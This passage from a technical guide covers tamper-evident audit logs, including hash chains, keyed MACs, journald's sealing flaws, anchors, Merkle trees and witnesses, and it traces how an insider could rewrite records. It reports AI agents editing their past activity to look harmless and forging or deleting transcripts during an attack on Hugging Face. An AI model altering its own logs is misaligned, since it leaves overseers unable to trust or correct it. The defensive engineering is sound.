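If Cho changes 45 to 46 in the toy chain and leaves the stored hashes alone, step 4 fails at entry 2, because the verifier computes 382 and the file contains 381. If he corrects that hash to 382, entry 2 passes, but step 3 fails at entry 3, which still lists 381 as its previous hash. He can keep correcting entries in this way until he has recomputed every hash to the end of the file. After that, only step 5 can detect the change, and only if he can't reach the outside copy.

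An investigator should therefore look at the entries on both sides of a reported fault. Some verifiers also report one edit twice. Bernstein's sample output shows a hash mismatch on line 42 and then a previous-hash mismatch on line 43, because that verifier checks line 43 against the hash it recomputed for line 42 instead of the one in the file.

Kodathala's aiAuthZ gateway records login results and decisions about agents' requests in one hash chain. Each row has a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash. The verifier reports whether the first break is a gap in the sequence, a wrong previous-row hash or a wrong hash for the row itself.

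In *Traceable World State*, Li (2026) tested a similar log that records changes in a robot's model of its surroundings. On 103 simulated recordings, the verifier detected all 412 introduced corruptions, and the hashes and other additions made the files 1.72 per cent larger than a plain log. In a separate set of tests, Li altered one property at a time in an otherwise valid log. These changes resemble careless edits more than tampering by an insider who recomputes the rest of the chain.

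Li's log also checks whether the events are consistent with each other. Each update names the version of the robot's state it starts from, and the verifier rejects an update that starts from the wrong one. A deployment log can copy this by recording which release each deployment replaces. If entry 58 records a deployment that replaced release 40, but the last release logged as going live was 39, at least one entry is missing or false, even if all the hashes match.

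How often to run these checks depends on the time they take. Li's program verifies the whole file before every addition, so writing 500 entries one at a time required about 125,000 entry checks and took 51.9 seconds. Verifying the finished file once took 0.14 seconds. A program can instead verify the file when it starts, keep the last hash in memory, and leave later checks to a separate schedule. The broker in *Names Are Not Objects* verifies the log at startup and will not add to a damaged one. Bernstein checks only the last 100 entries at startup, which would miss an edit to an older entry, and also recommends running the full verifier every 15 minutes.

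Bernstein warns against recomputing the hashes to stop the alarm when the chain breaks, because this destroys the evidence. It is better to preserve the broken file, compare it with any copy sent to another system, and start a new chain. Bernstein's new chain starts again from 64 zeros, so nothing in it refers to the old one. A company should put the old chain's last hash in the first entry of the new chain. Otherwise, someone could later discard the old file without leaving a gap.

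### Encoding the fields

If the log program joins an entry's fields without marking where each one ends, an insider can change the entry without changing its hash, even without finding a collision in SHA-256. For example, if the program writes the release number followed directly by the server number, release 1 on server 12 and release 11 on server 2 both become "112" and produce the same hash.

One remedy is to write the fields in a fixed order, each preceded by its length. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) uses this method for a log of decisions about AI requests. The program also puts a label for the record type before the data it hashes, so that the hash of a request can't pass for the hash of something else.

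Canonical JSON, which also suits the manifest, is easier for people to read. Li's log uses it and rejects values such as infinity, which JSON has no standard way to write. The hashed data must exclude the entry's own hash, which isn't known until the data has been hashed. Li includes the format's version number in each hash so that an insider can't get an old entry read under new rules.

Most audit files put each entry on its own line. If an error message or other free text contains a line break followed by text that looks like an entry, a program that doesn't escape the line break will write a false entry into the file. JSON avoids this by writing a line break inside a value as the two characters `\n`.

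### Why a hash on every line is not a chain

Hashing every line of an audit file does not by itself create a chain. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes an audit log as hash-chained, but each line carries only a hash of its own content. The published verifier recomputes each line's hash separately and never compares one line with the next.

If Cho deletes the line that records his deployment, every remaining line still matches its own hash, so the verifier reports no fault. He can also swap two lines or insert a line from last month without detection. To edit a line, he only needs to recompute that line's hash.

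The verifier also keeps only the first 16 characters (64 bits) of each hash. An insider who prepares two versions of a line could give them the same shortened hash in about 2³² (four billion) attempts, which an ordinary computer can make quickly. Cho doesn't need this attack, though, because he can replace the hash itself.

Adding sequence numbers to the separate hashes would expose a deletion, but Cho could hide it by renumbering and rehashing the later lines, which takes about as much effort as recomputing an ordinary chain. An outside copy of the chain's head is enough to reveal a change to any earlier line, whereas with separate hashes the company would have to keep a copy of every one. Madatha acknowledges that the design's integrity controls, including the log, don't protect against someone with privileged access to the machine.

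### Recording intent and outcome

If the pipeline writes an entry only after a deployment, Cho can deploy an altered policy text and crash the log program before it records anything. If the pipeline writes an entry only before a deployment, the log may record a deployment that never happened. The pipeline should therefore write two entries, one before the deployment to record the intent and one after it to record the outcome.

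*Names Are Not Objects* describes a broker that writes an authorisation record before it runs an operation and a final record afterwards. The broker doesn't run the operation if it can't write the authorisation record. If it can't write the final record, it reports an audit failure, because it can't undo the operation.

In the example company, entry 57 might record that Cho is about to deploy a release with a particular root hash, and entry 58 that the deployment succeeded. If the power fails between them, entry 57 has no matching outcome. The release may or may not have gone live, so someone has to compare the files on the server with the manifest and record the result in a new entry. An alarm for any intent that has no outcome after ten minutes would alert staff to check.

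Kodathala's gateway logs its decision before an agent's action can take effect. By default, it only returns "allow" or "deny" and leaves the agent's software to act on that decision. Its hash chain can therefore prove that the gateway allowed a deployment, but not that the deployment took place.

After a crash, the pipeline may resend a request because it never received an answer. Each request needs its own identifier so that the log doesn't record one deployment twice. When Beshane's program receives a request with the same identifier and content as one it has already logged, it returns the original answer without adding an entry. It rejects a request that reuses an identifier with different content.

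### When an entry counts as saved

When a program writes an audit entry to a file, the operating system usually keeps the entry in memory for a while before sending it to the disk. This lets the program continue immediately, but a power failure during that time erases the entry. To prevent this, the program can request a sync, which makes the operating system write the data to the disk and confirm that it has done so. Beshane points out that no design can respond before saving anything and also guarantee that the entry will survive a crash.

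Beshane's program lets its user choose among three modes and returns a signed receipt with each decision. The receipt states whether the program waited for the disk. Beshane measured the cost on one Apple computer with four parallel workers:

| What the program does before answering | Median time | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the decision without logging it | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
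| Hands the signed entry to the operating system | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Syncs the entry's data | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Syncs the data and all the file's details | 16.0 ms | 244 |

Waiting for the disk made each request about 113 times slower than handing the entry to the operating system. The ratio will differ on other disks, but it helps in judging faster designs. Kodathala reports that a decision, including two database writes, takes at most 0.03 milliseconds. That is probably too fast for a disk to have confirmed the writes, so a power failure just afterwards might erase the record of an action the gateway had already allowed. *Names Are Not Objects* states this risk explicitly. Syncing each record is optional in its broker, and the paper's measurements were taken with syncing off.

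For deployments, approvals and account changes, the company should always wait for the log entry to reach the disk. It may make a few dozen of these a day, and nobody will notice a 16-millisecond delay. For a log of every prompt sent to the chatbot, 240 entries a second may be too few. The log program can collect entries for a moment and sync them together, answering each request only after the shared sync. If syncing 50 entries takes no longer than syncing one, 240 syncs a second would save 12,000 entries a second.

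The log program also needs a rule for a full or broken disk. Beshane's program stops accepting requests after a failed write. If it skipped the entry and carried on, the gap in the sequence would look like a deletion. Stopping is reasonable for a deployment log, although an insider could block an urgent repair by filling the disk. The company can reduce that risk with reserved disk space and an early warning.

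### Recovery after a crash

A crash can leave a partial entry at the end of the file. Li's prototype doesn't handle this case. It verifies the whole file before each addition, so a partial entry would stop it from writing anything more until someone repaired the file.

Beshane's program puts the length of each entry before its contents, so after a restart it can distinguish an unfinished entry from a damaged one. It removes an unfinished entry only at the end of the file and stops if any complete entry is corrupt. Each entry also has a checksum, a short value that catches accidental damage, but Beshane notes that a privileged operator could recompute it. Opening and checking 100,000 entries took 0.67 seconds, so a thorough check needn't delay a restart for long.

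An insider can disguise a deletion as crash damage. Cho could cut the last entry, entry 58, in half and restart the program, which would then delete the remaining fragment. The program should therefore save the fragment in a separate file and record the repair as a new entry. A receipt held by the pipeline is better evidence, because if it confirms that entry 58 reached the disk, an ordinary crash can't explain why half of the entry is missing.

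After a restart, the logging program should read the last hash from the file. While it runs, it keeps that hash in memory, so other tools mustn't shorten the file. Bernstein warns about a common log-archiving setting that copies the file and then empties the original. The program would then link new entries to a hash that is no longer in the live file, which would make ordinary maintenance look like tampering.

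### A single ordered writer

Every entry includes the previous entry's hash, so two programs can't safely extend the same chain at once. If both read entry 57 and then write, the file can end up with two entries numbered 58 that have the same previous hash, and entry 59 can follow only one of them. One program may also overwrite the other's entry. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured a loss of 9.66 per cent of records with two concurrent writers and 31.32 per cent with eight. Using a file lock, a single write per record and a sync to disk ended the losses.

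Inside one program, a queue can put the entries in order. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, uses one because two parts of the same program might otherwise link their entries to the same previous hash. The queue doesn't help if someone accidentally starts a second copy of the program. Beshane's program also requests an exclusive write lock on the log's folder from the operating system, so a second copy can't open the folder for writing until the first releases the lock.

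Adding workers doesn't make a single chain faster. With syncing on, Beshane's program handled about 243 requests a second whether it had one, four or eight workers. The extra workers only added waiting time, raising the median time per request from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 with eight.

A company with many servers can send all their events to one log service, or each server can keep its own chain and regularly send that chain's head to a central chain. Separate chains keep working when the network fails, but they show only the rough order of events on different servers. If Ana's approval and Cho's deployment are in different chains, an investigator may not be able to prove which came first. Release events are few enough to share a single chain.

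### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

An audit log may contain personal data that the company must later erase, for example under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If an entry's hash covers a customer's address directly, removing the address breaks the chain just as tampering would. Before writing the first entry, the company therefore has to design the log so that personal data can be erased without breaking the chain.

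The usual solution is to keep the personal data outside the chain and put only its hash in the entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) separates the full content of an AI agent's action from a short record that contains the content's hash, and chains only the records. *Mandato* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions against signed permissions, does the same for sensitive values in a request. The company can later reveal such a value to an auditor, who can check it against the hash.

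Suppose a customer complains that the chatbot gave out her address. The log entry for the complaint contains a hash of her message, and the message itself is in another database. When she asks for erasure, the company deletes the message and leaves the entry alone. The chain still verifies because the entry's hash covers the message's hash, not its text. Nobody can read the message, but the log still shows that a complaint arrived and when.

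Beshane warns that hashing doesn't keep short or predictable values confidential. A computer that tests a billion hashes a second would try all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers in ten seconds. The remedy, as for a policy text published only as a hash, is to add a long random value before hashing. The company must delete that value together with the data.

Kodathala's gateway encrypts messages and the details of agents' requests, and its row hashes cover digests and decisions instead of the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears the encrypted fields, marks the row as redacted and adds an entry recording the redaction. He calls this crypto-erasure, a term that usually means destroying the key and leaving the unreadable data in place. Clearing the fields doesn't affect old copies in backups, while destroying the key makes every copy unreadable if the backups don't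 contain the key. The gateway encrypts everything under one master key, so destroying it would erase everybody's data. Erasing only one customer's data this way would require a separate key for each customer.

Erasure also gives an insider an excuse to destroy evidence. Cho could claim that a privacy request covers the details of his own deployment. The actor, action, release hash and outcome should therefore stay in the part of the entry that nobody can erase, and deleting anything else should require a second person's approval. The verifier can then treat missing data as a fault unless the log contains an entry authorising its removal.

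Employees' names are personal data too, but the company needs them for as long as someone might have to investigate. It can record staff numbers in the log and keep the list of names elsewhere. When the retention period for old entries ends, the company can delete them in one continuous block from the start of the log and keep the hash of the last deleted entry as the new starting value. The remaining entries can still be verified from that value, provided that someone other than the log's administrator has signed it.

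## Stopping the log's administrators from rewriting it

A hash chain exposes Cho's edit only if he leaves the later hashes alone, and he has no reason to do so. In the toy chain, the entries 12, 45, 7 and 88 gave the hashes 43, 381, 851 and 547. Cho runs the log, so he can delete the last entry and its hash. The remaining hashes, 43, 381 and 851, are still consistent, so the verifier finds no fault. He can also change 45 to 46 and recompute every hash from that entry on. The new chain, 43, 382, 882 and 511, also passes verification.

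Suppose an auditor had kept a note of "4 entries, head 547". The shortened file has only three entries, and the rewritten file has 511 where the note has 547. Either way, the auditor knows that someone has changed the log. As the log grows, the auditor can use the count to find which hash to compare. When the file has 900 entries, the hash of entry 4 must still be 547.

*BioFirewall*, a program that screens AI-written plans for editing genomes, keeps a hash-chained audit log, but the same administrators control the log and the verifier (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026). They can shorten the log or recompute it from any point, so the chain detects accidents and tampering by unprivileged users but not a rewrite by an administrator. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues state this limit more plainly than most developers do. They explain that every prefix of a valid chain is also valid, so a truncated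 log looks the same as a short one. Their verifier accepts a head hash and an entry count from outside, but the company that installs the program has to find somewhere to keep them.

### The Ubiquiti case

In December 2020, a senior developer at Ubiquiti, a wireless equipment maker, downloaded gigabytes of the company's confidential data. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, which calls the company only "Company-1", reports in *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (2023) that he altered log retention policies to conceal what he had done and renamed session files to make his sessions appear to be coworkers'.

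He then joined the team repairing the damage and, while on it, anonymously demanded 50 bitcoin from the company, then worth about $1.9 million. When the company refused, he published some of the files. After the FBI searched his home, he posed as a whistleblower and prompted false news stories about the breach. The company's share price fell by about 20 per cent, a loss of more than $4 billion in market value.

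The same office's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Pleads Guilty To Stealing Confidential Data* (2023) adds that he was the company's cloud administrator. He hid his internet address with a commercial privacy service, but an outage at his home briefly exposed it. He told the FBI that he had not used the service before the breach was discovered, but records showed that he had bought it about six months before the theft.

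A retention policy sets how long a system keeps its logs, so an insider who shortens it can destroy evidence without editing an entry. The system then deletes the logs itself, and the deletion looks routine. A company should therefore treat a change to the policy as a sensitive action that needs a second person's approval.

AI agents have also tried to alter evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which an agent was publicly challenged over malicious code it had submitted, then edited its earlier activity to look harmless. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an independent investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that same month. The investigation documented attempts to forge, edit or delete parts of the transcripts.

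The remedies differ in what the company must keep away from whoever wants to rewrite the log.

| Remedy | What the insider must not control | Does it expose a rewrite? | Does it expose a truncation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key off the machine | The key and the program that uses it | Yes | Not by itself |
| Keys that change and disappear | Every key from before the intrusion | Yes, for earlier entries | Only if seals are due at fixed times |
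| Write-once storage | The storage account and its retention setting | It blocks the rewrite | It blocks the deletion until retention ends |
| Anchor | The outside copy of the head and count | Yes, up to the last anchor | Yes, up to the last anchor |
| Witnesses | Most of the witnesses | Yes, up to the last signed head | Yes, up to the last signed head |

### A secret key off the machine

To stop Cho from repairing the chain, the company can replace the ordinary hash with a MAC, which requires a secret key *k*:

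h_i = MAC(k, h_(i−1), entry_i)

Cho can still change 45 to 46, but without *k* he can't compute the new value for that entry or any later one. This protects the log from someone who can write to the file but can't get the key. The protection fails if the log program keeps the key in its memory or settings, because whoever administers the machine can read both.

The certificates that BioFirewall issues for approved plans illustrate the difference. By default, it signs them with a development key held in the same process as the screening program. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues warn that such a signature proves only that nobody without access to that process has altered the certificate. For real use, they call for a key in a separate hardware module or managed store, a separate signing service, and checks by a party that can't sign, which digital signatures allow but MACs don't.

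Moving the key doesn't help if the signing service accepts every request, because Cho could send it the altered entries one by one and get a new valid chain. The service should store the number and hash of the last entry it processed and reject any request that doesn't continue from there. This record also exposes truncation. Without it, a keyed chain is as easy to shorten as an ordinary one, since the remaining codes stay valid.

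### Keys that change and disappear

A logging machine often has to work without a separate signing service, for example when the network is down. In 1997, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed that such a machine regularly change its key and erase the old one. Somebody who breaks in later finds only the current key and can't use it to forge earlier entries. Cryptographers call this property forward security.

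Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, built a complete log on the idea. In simplified notation, the machine starts with a key k_1, and a trusted computer elsewhere keeps a copy. For each entry, the machine does the following:

1. It encrypts the entry: c_i = Encrypt(H("encrypt", k_i), entry_i).
2. It extends the hash chain: h_i = H(h_(i−1), c_i).
3. It computes a tag: t_i = MAC(k_i, h_i).
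4. It derives the next key, k_(i+1) = H("next", k_i), and erases k_i.

The quoted words are fixed labels that keep the encryption key different from the next key in the sequence. Nobody can reverse the hash function in step 4 to get k_i from k_(i+1).

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine after four entries and finds k_5. To change entry 2, he needs new tags for entries 2, 3 and 4, which require the keys k_2, k_3 and k_4. Those keys no longer exist on the machine, but an auditor with k_1 can derive them and will find that the tags don't match. The encryption also stops him from reading what the log already contains about him. Schneier and Kelsey promise only that he can't read earlier entries, or alter or destroy them without detection, and he can still write whatever he likes from entry 5 onwards.

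If the intruder deletes entry 4, he can't write a replacement, because that also needs k_4. Any new entry he adds will have a tag made with k_5 or a later key, and the auditor will notice that k_4 was skipped. But if he deletes entry 4 and adds nothing, the log ends at entry 3. To detect this, the auditor needs some other reason to expect a fourth entry, such as a rule that the machine writes one every few minutes.

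The design assumes that the insider gains access after the machine has erased the keys. That is reasonable for someone who steals a password, or for an AI agent that gains administrator rights halfway through a task, but it is a poor assumption for Cho. If he set up the machine, he could have copied k_1 on the first day, which would let him forge the whole log. If he copied the key in March, he can forge everything since March. Someone else should install the first key, although Cho may still be able to read the current one. A backup or a virtual machine snapshot may also preserve an old key after the machine erases it.

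### The flaws in systemd's journal sealing

The best-known implementation is in journald, the logging program that almost every modern Linux distribution installs by default as part of systemd, the software that starts and manages a machine's services. Journald has offered forward-secure sealing since 2012, but an administrator has to create the keys before sealing takes effect.

Journald changes its key every 15 minutes by default, instead of after each entry. At the end of each period it computes a MAC, called a seal, over the new entries and erases the key. An intruder who gains access at 8:35 finds the key for 8:30 to 8:45, so he can rewrite an entry from 8:32 but shouldn't be able to rewrite one from 8:13. *Practical Secure Logging* (Marson and Poettering, 2013) describes the key generator, which lets an auditor compute any key in the sequence directly. With a plain hash, an auditor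 checking one period from last year would first have to derive tens of thousands of keys.

Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, found three flaws that had been there from the start. The worst made the seals worthless, because the verifier rejected newer entries sealed with an old key but accepted older entries sealed with a new one. The intruder at 8:35 could therefore rewrite the entry from 8:13, seal it with the key he had just found, and pass the check.

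Another flaw let an intruder truncate the log. Journald wrote no seal for a period without entries, so an intruder could delete the most recent sealed periods and let logging resume, and an auditor couldn't tell the deleted periods from quiet ones. The remaining flaw was that the seals didn't cover the index journald uses to filter entries, for example by service, and the verifier's checks on that index were incomplete. An intruder could hide an entry from someone who viewed the log through a filter, even though the entry was still in the file.

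Dörre and Ottenhues reported the flaws in January 2023 and say that systemd's developers stopped replying in March. The two researchers later submitted patches themselves. Version 255 of systemd, released in December 2023, rejects entries whose time doesn't match their key and requires an unbroken sequence of periods. Its fix for truncation is weaker than the one Dörre and Ottenhues proposed. If journald stopped during the last full period before the break-in, for example because the machine restarted, an intruder can still remove the entries written after the stop.

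NVD, the US vulnerability database, labels its entry for the index problem, *CVE-2023-31437*, "disputed" and notes that the vendor reportedly denied that any of the findings was a vulnerability. That denial is hard to accept for the flaw that let an intruder forge any past log entry, because sealing is meant to prevent such forgery.

Clock changes cause a different problem. Systemd co-creator Lennart Poettering explains in *Tempering the Logging Data when Knowing the Verification Key / Time Synchronization*, a message to the project's mailing list, that journald can catch up when the clock jumps forward but can't recover an erased key when it jumps back. He suggests waiting until the machine has the correct time before writing the journal to disk.

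A mathematical proof doesn't guarantee that such a design is safe. *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes* (Hartung, 2017) presents four attacks on published schemes that all came with security proofs, and identifies the errors in the proofs. Dörre and Ottenhues prove their repaired scheme secure, but only for a simplified journal without the index. A company that relies on sealing should copy the log to a separate machine for checking, and test the verifier with forged files.

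### Write-once storage

Write-once storage lets users add data but not change or delete it until a set date. It used to require special disks, but cloud providers now offer it as a setting. If the log program copies each entry there, an investigator can still read the original after Cho rewrites his own file.

The protection depends on who controls the storage. Some services have a weaker mode that lets specially authorised users delete data early, so it does not restrict an administrator with that permission. In the stricter mode, nobody can shorten the retention period of data already stored, but the account's owner may still be able to close the account. Cho could also set a short retention period for new entries or point the log program at a different folder. Using a separate account, with a different administrator who alone can set the retention period, removes most of these options.

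Each entry also has to reach the write-once storage before Cho can edit it. If the log program collects entries for ten minutes and then uploads them together, he has up to ten minutes to edit the batch. Write-once storage doesn't stop him from adding a second version of the log later and claiming it is the real one, so the storage service should record when each file arrived. The entries should not contain personal data, because the company may be unable to erase it on request.

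*Agent Flight Recorder* describes a hash chain on write-once storage as sufficient for internal audits. That is reasonable if the company trusts whoever runs the storage account. An outsider who suspects the company's management needs evidence that is outside management's control.

### Anchors

An anchor is a copy of the log's head and entry count, kept where its administrators can't change it. Each anchor is only 64 characters and a number, so an auditor can keep years of them in a small file or print them. To check the log, the auditor recomputes the chain and compares the hash at each anchored count with the anchored head.

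The copy has to be kept where the log's administrators can't change it. Even if the auditor is an outsider, Dev can replace the heads if they are sent to a mailbox on the company's own server. The auditor, not Cho, should also run the comparison. Brömme argues more generally that an append-only log run by the same people as the system may expose tampering, but still requires everyone to trust those people.

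A timestamping authority can help establish the date. It receives a hash, adds the time and signs both, which shows that the hash existed by then. The authority never sees the log, and it signs whatever anyone sends. Cho could therefore have it stamp two heads for the same hour, one honest and one false, and later produce whichever suits him. To prevent this, the company needs either somebody else to collect every stamp, or a rule that only the first head stamped for each hour counts and a public place to look up that head.

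### Working out the anchor interval

Suppose the log program sends an anchor every hour. The 02:00 anchor covers everything up to entry 56. At 02:14, Cho deploys an altered policy text, which adds entries 57 and 58. No outside copy covers these entries until 03:00, so he has 46 minutes to delete them or replace them with harmless ones. The 03:00 anchor will then match the false version.

With hourly anchoring, an administrator can rewrite up to 60 minutes of entries, because an entry written just after one anchor isn't protected until the next. An entry written at a random time is exposed for 30 minutes on average, but an insider can choose to act just after an anchor. If an anchor takes five minutes to reach the auditor, the maximum rises to 65 minutes. If one anchor also fails and nobody notices, it rises to 125 minutes.

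Sending anchors more often narrows the gap, and even one a minute, or 1,440 a day, is a trivial amount of data. For a deployment, the company can close the gap almost entirely. The pipeline already logs each intended deployment before it acts, so it can send that entry's head to the auditor's server and wait for a signed receipt before putting the release into service. If Cho then deletes entry 57, the log will no longer match the receipt, which he can't alter. The outcome in entry 58 is unprotected until the next anchor, but an intended deployment with no recorded outcome is a reason to investigate.

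This makes deployments depend on the auditor's server. If it goes down, the company must either stop deploying or use its emergency procedure. Whoever runs the anchoring program can also delay routine anchors. *Agent Flight Recorder* recommends that an outside party monitor whether anchors arrive on time. The auditor's server can raise an alarm when one is more than a few minutes late.

### Merkle-tree logs

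With a plain chain, proving that one entry belongs to an anchored log means handing over every entry after it. Suppose a log has 1,048,576 entries and an auditor asks about one in the middle. At 512 bytes each, the entry size in *Agent Flight Recorder*, the later entries would total about 268 megabytes. The auditor would also see about half a million entries that may be unrelated to the question.

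A Merkle tree, the kind of hash tree that public release logs use, reduces this to a few hundred bytes. The internet specification RFC 9162 uses one for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Its rules for hashing entries and combining them are

leaf = H(0, entry) and parent = H(1, left, right)

If the log has four entries, the log program hashes each into a leaf, L1 to L4. It combines L1 with L2 to get P, and L3 with L4 to get Q. The root of the tree is H(1, P, Q), and the company anchors the root instead of the head of a chain. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, Cho supplies the entry, L4 and P. The auditor hashes the entry to get L3, combines it with L4 to get Q, combines P with Q, and compares the result with the anchored root.

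The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each level halves the number of items. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total.

The 0 and 1 in the formulas distinguish entries from pairs of hashes. Without them, Cho could present the pair L1 and L2 as a single entry. When a batch doesn't fill the tree, the *Agent Flight Recorder* program repeats the last leaf, so three entries *a*, *b*, *c* have the same root as *a*, *b*, *c*, *c*. The repeated sequence number would reveal the false copy in that program, but in general the anchor should include the number of entries as well as the root.

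Cho can also use a tree to prove that he has only added entries to the log. Suppose the auditor has the root R4 from when the log had four entries, and Cho now presents a root for eight. He supplies S, the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. If H(1, R4, S) equals the new root, the first four entries haven't changed. Under RFC 9162, such a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes for a log of 1,048,576 entries. With a plain chain, the auditor would have to process every new entry.

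*Agent Flight Recorder* tested what each layer detects by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last event, because no later event contains its hash. Adding a Merkle tree over each batch of 100 events exposed the tampering at all ten, because the stored root of the last batch no longer matched.

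These figures overstate the chain's protection. If the tests had recomputed the later hashes after each edit, as Cho would, the chain alone would have detected nothing at any position. The Merkle result also depends on the attacker being unable to replace the stored roots. According to the paper, detecting that the end of the log has been cut off after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

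### Witnesses against two versions of the log

An insider can show two auditors different logs. Cho could show the security team the true chain, with the head 547, and show a customer's auditor the chain ending in 511. Both chains have four entries, and both verify. If Cho extends each chain consistently, neither auditor will find a fault, because each compares the log only with earlier heads of the same version. Engineers call this equivocation, or a split view.

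The auditors could catch Cho by comparing heads, and some systems automate this. Another option is to use witnesses, independent organisations that each remember the latest head they have signed for a log. When Cho presents a new head, each witness requires a consistency proof and signs only if the new log extends the old one. Auditors accept a head only if enough witnesses have signed it. Witnesses don't need to see the entries, so even a competitor or a university could be one.

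The number of signatures to require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose there are *n* witnesses and each head needs *k* signatures. To get two conflicting heads accepted, Cho needs *k* signatures on each, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness would never do.

| Witnesses | Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for two versions | Witnesses that can be offline |
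|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Requiring only three of the five witnesses therefore gives little protection, since one corrupt witness is enough to defeat it. Requiring four is a sensible compromise. The calculation assumes that the witnesses are independent. If Dev administers the servers of three of them, all three count as dishonest.

### Public blockchains

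A public blockchain is a record that many unrelated computers maintain, and nobody can change an old part of it without overpowering or persuading a large share of them. Everyone reads the same record, so it can replace a group of chosen witnesses. Companies only need to store a hash of the log there, so the log itself stays private.

*Agent Flight Recorder* divides its log into batches and computes a Merkle root M_t for each. It then links the batches:

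R_t = H(M_t, R_(t−1))

A small program on the blockchain stores R_t, a pointer to the previous value, the batch number and the sender's identity. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next batch's pointer refers to a missing value. If the same sender anchors two values for one batch number, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. Readers must know in advance which sender identity belongs to the company. Otherwise, Cho could anchor a false log under a new identity and present it as the official one.

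The paper measured the work of storing an anchor in 100 transactions on a test network, at an average of 91,800 units of gas, the measure by which Ethereum charges for computation. The prices are projections. At an assumed fee of 30 billionths of an ether per unit and $2,500 per ether, one anchor on the main Ethereum network costs about $6.89. On a layer 2 network, which bundles many transactions before recording them on Ethereum, the assumed fee is 3,000 times lower. For 100,000 events at one per second, the results were:

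| Events per anchor | Time open to rewriting | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

At the same prices, the example company's hourly anchors would cost about $60,000 a year on Ethereum and $20 on a layer 2 network. Real fees vary widely, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure. Many layer 2 networks depend on a single operator to order transactions. If that operator fails, anchors already recorded remain valid, but new ones are delayed, which gives administrators longer to rewrite log entries that haven't been anchored yet.

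Brömme points out that an anchor proves a record existed no later than the time the network confirmed it, which may be well after the event. Two anchors may appear in the wrong order because one carried a higher fee, so the sequence of events has to come from the log's own numbering. The blockchain doesn't store the log, so if Cho destroys every copy, the anchor proves that a log existed but can't restore its entries.

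Private blockchains, which only approved members can write to, are cheaper, but their security again depends on who runs them. *Verity* (Srivastava, Atre and colleagues, 2019) uses one to detect database administrators who alter data and then edit the logs and login records to hide it. It stores a hash of each database row on the blockchain and checks it whenever someone reads the row. *Verity* assumes that the blockchain's members are not exactly the same people as the administrators, or at least that they won't all collude. If Cho and Dev ran every member's computer, they could rewrite the blockchain as easily as the log.

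*Agent Flight Recorder* finds public blockchains most useful when two organisations in a dispute never agreed on a neutral party to hold the evidence. It didn't test them against cheaper alternatives. If the parties can agree on an auditor beforehand, a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be simpler and cheaper. The example company could start with an outside auditor who receives a head every minute and a receipt for every deployment, and add a public anchor if a customer or regulator doubts the auditor's independence.

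## What a valid log cannot show: missing and false entries

An auditor who holds every anchor can detect a rewritten log, but not an event that was never logged. Suppose Cho skips the pipeline and copies an altered policy text straight onto a live server. No program writes an entry, so he has nothing to delete. Every hash in the log is still correct, and the head still matches the auditor's copy.

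A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the log program wrote them, and completeness if it contains an entry for every event it was supposed to record. Hash chains, signatures and anchors protect only integrity. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a design for investigating harm caused by groups of AI agents, states that tamper-evident logging never proves completeness. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as an explicit non-goal. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades the integrity of agents' records on four levels (none, append-only, hash-chained and signed), and a log with half its events missing could still reach the top level.

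### Why a valid log can't rule out a forbidden act

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a proof of this limit. It concerns AI agents that keep their own logs, but the reasoning applies equally to people. In the example company it runs as follows:

1. Cho can act without creating a log entry.
2. The hashes, signatures and anchors depend only on the entries in the log.
3. A forbidden act that creates no entry therefore leaves all of them unchanged.
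4. The auditor has no evidence except the log and its anchors.
5. Imagine an October in which the company deployed three approved releases and nothing else happened. Now imagine the same October, except that Cho also copied an altered policy text to a server on the 12th. The auditor receives identical evidence in both cases.
6. Any rule for judging that evidence must give the same verdict in both cases. "Nothing forbidden happened" would be right in one and wrong in the other, so a rule that never errs has to answer "undecidable".

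Stronger cryptography doesn't help, because Cho doesn't need to break any. Sequence numbers don't help either, because the log program assigns a number only when it writes an entry. But the company can change the fourth premise by having a component outside Cho's control also record copies to the server. The auditor can then tell the two Octobers apart.

Zhao recommends specifying four things before anyone examines a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim "No unapproved change went live" doesn't meet this standard. The company could instead claim that every release its live servers loaded in October had Ben's signed approval, and name the two records an auditor should compare.

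A finding covers only the period investigated. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outside researchers investigate only the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The agents had been breaking into systems for two months.

### One entry can prove a violation

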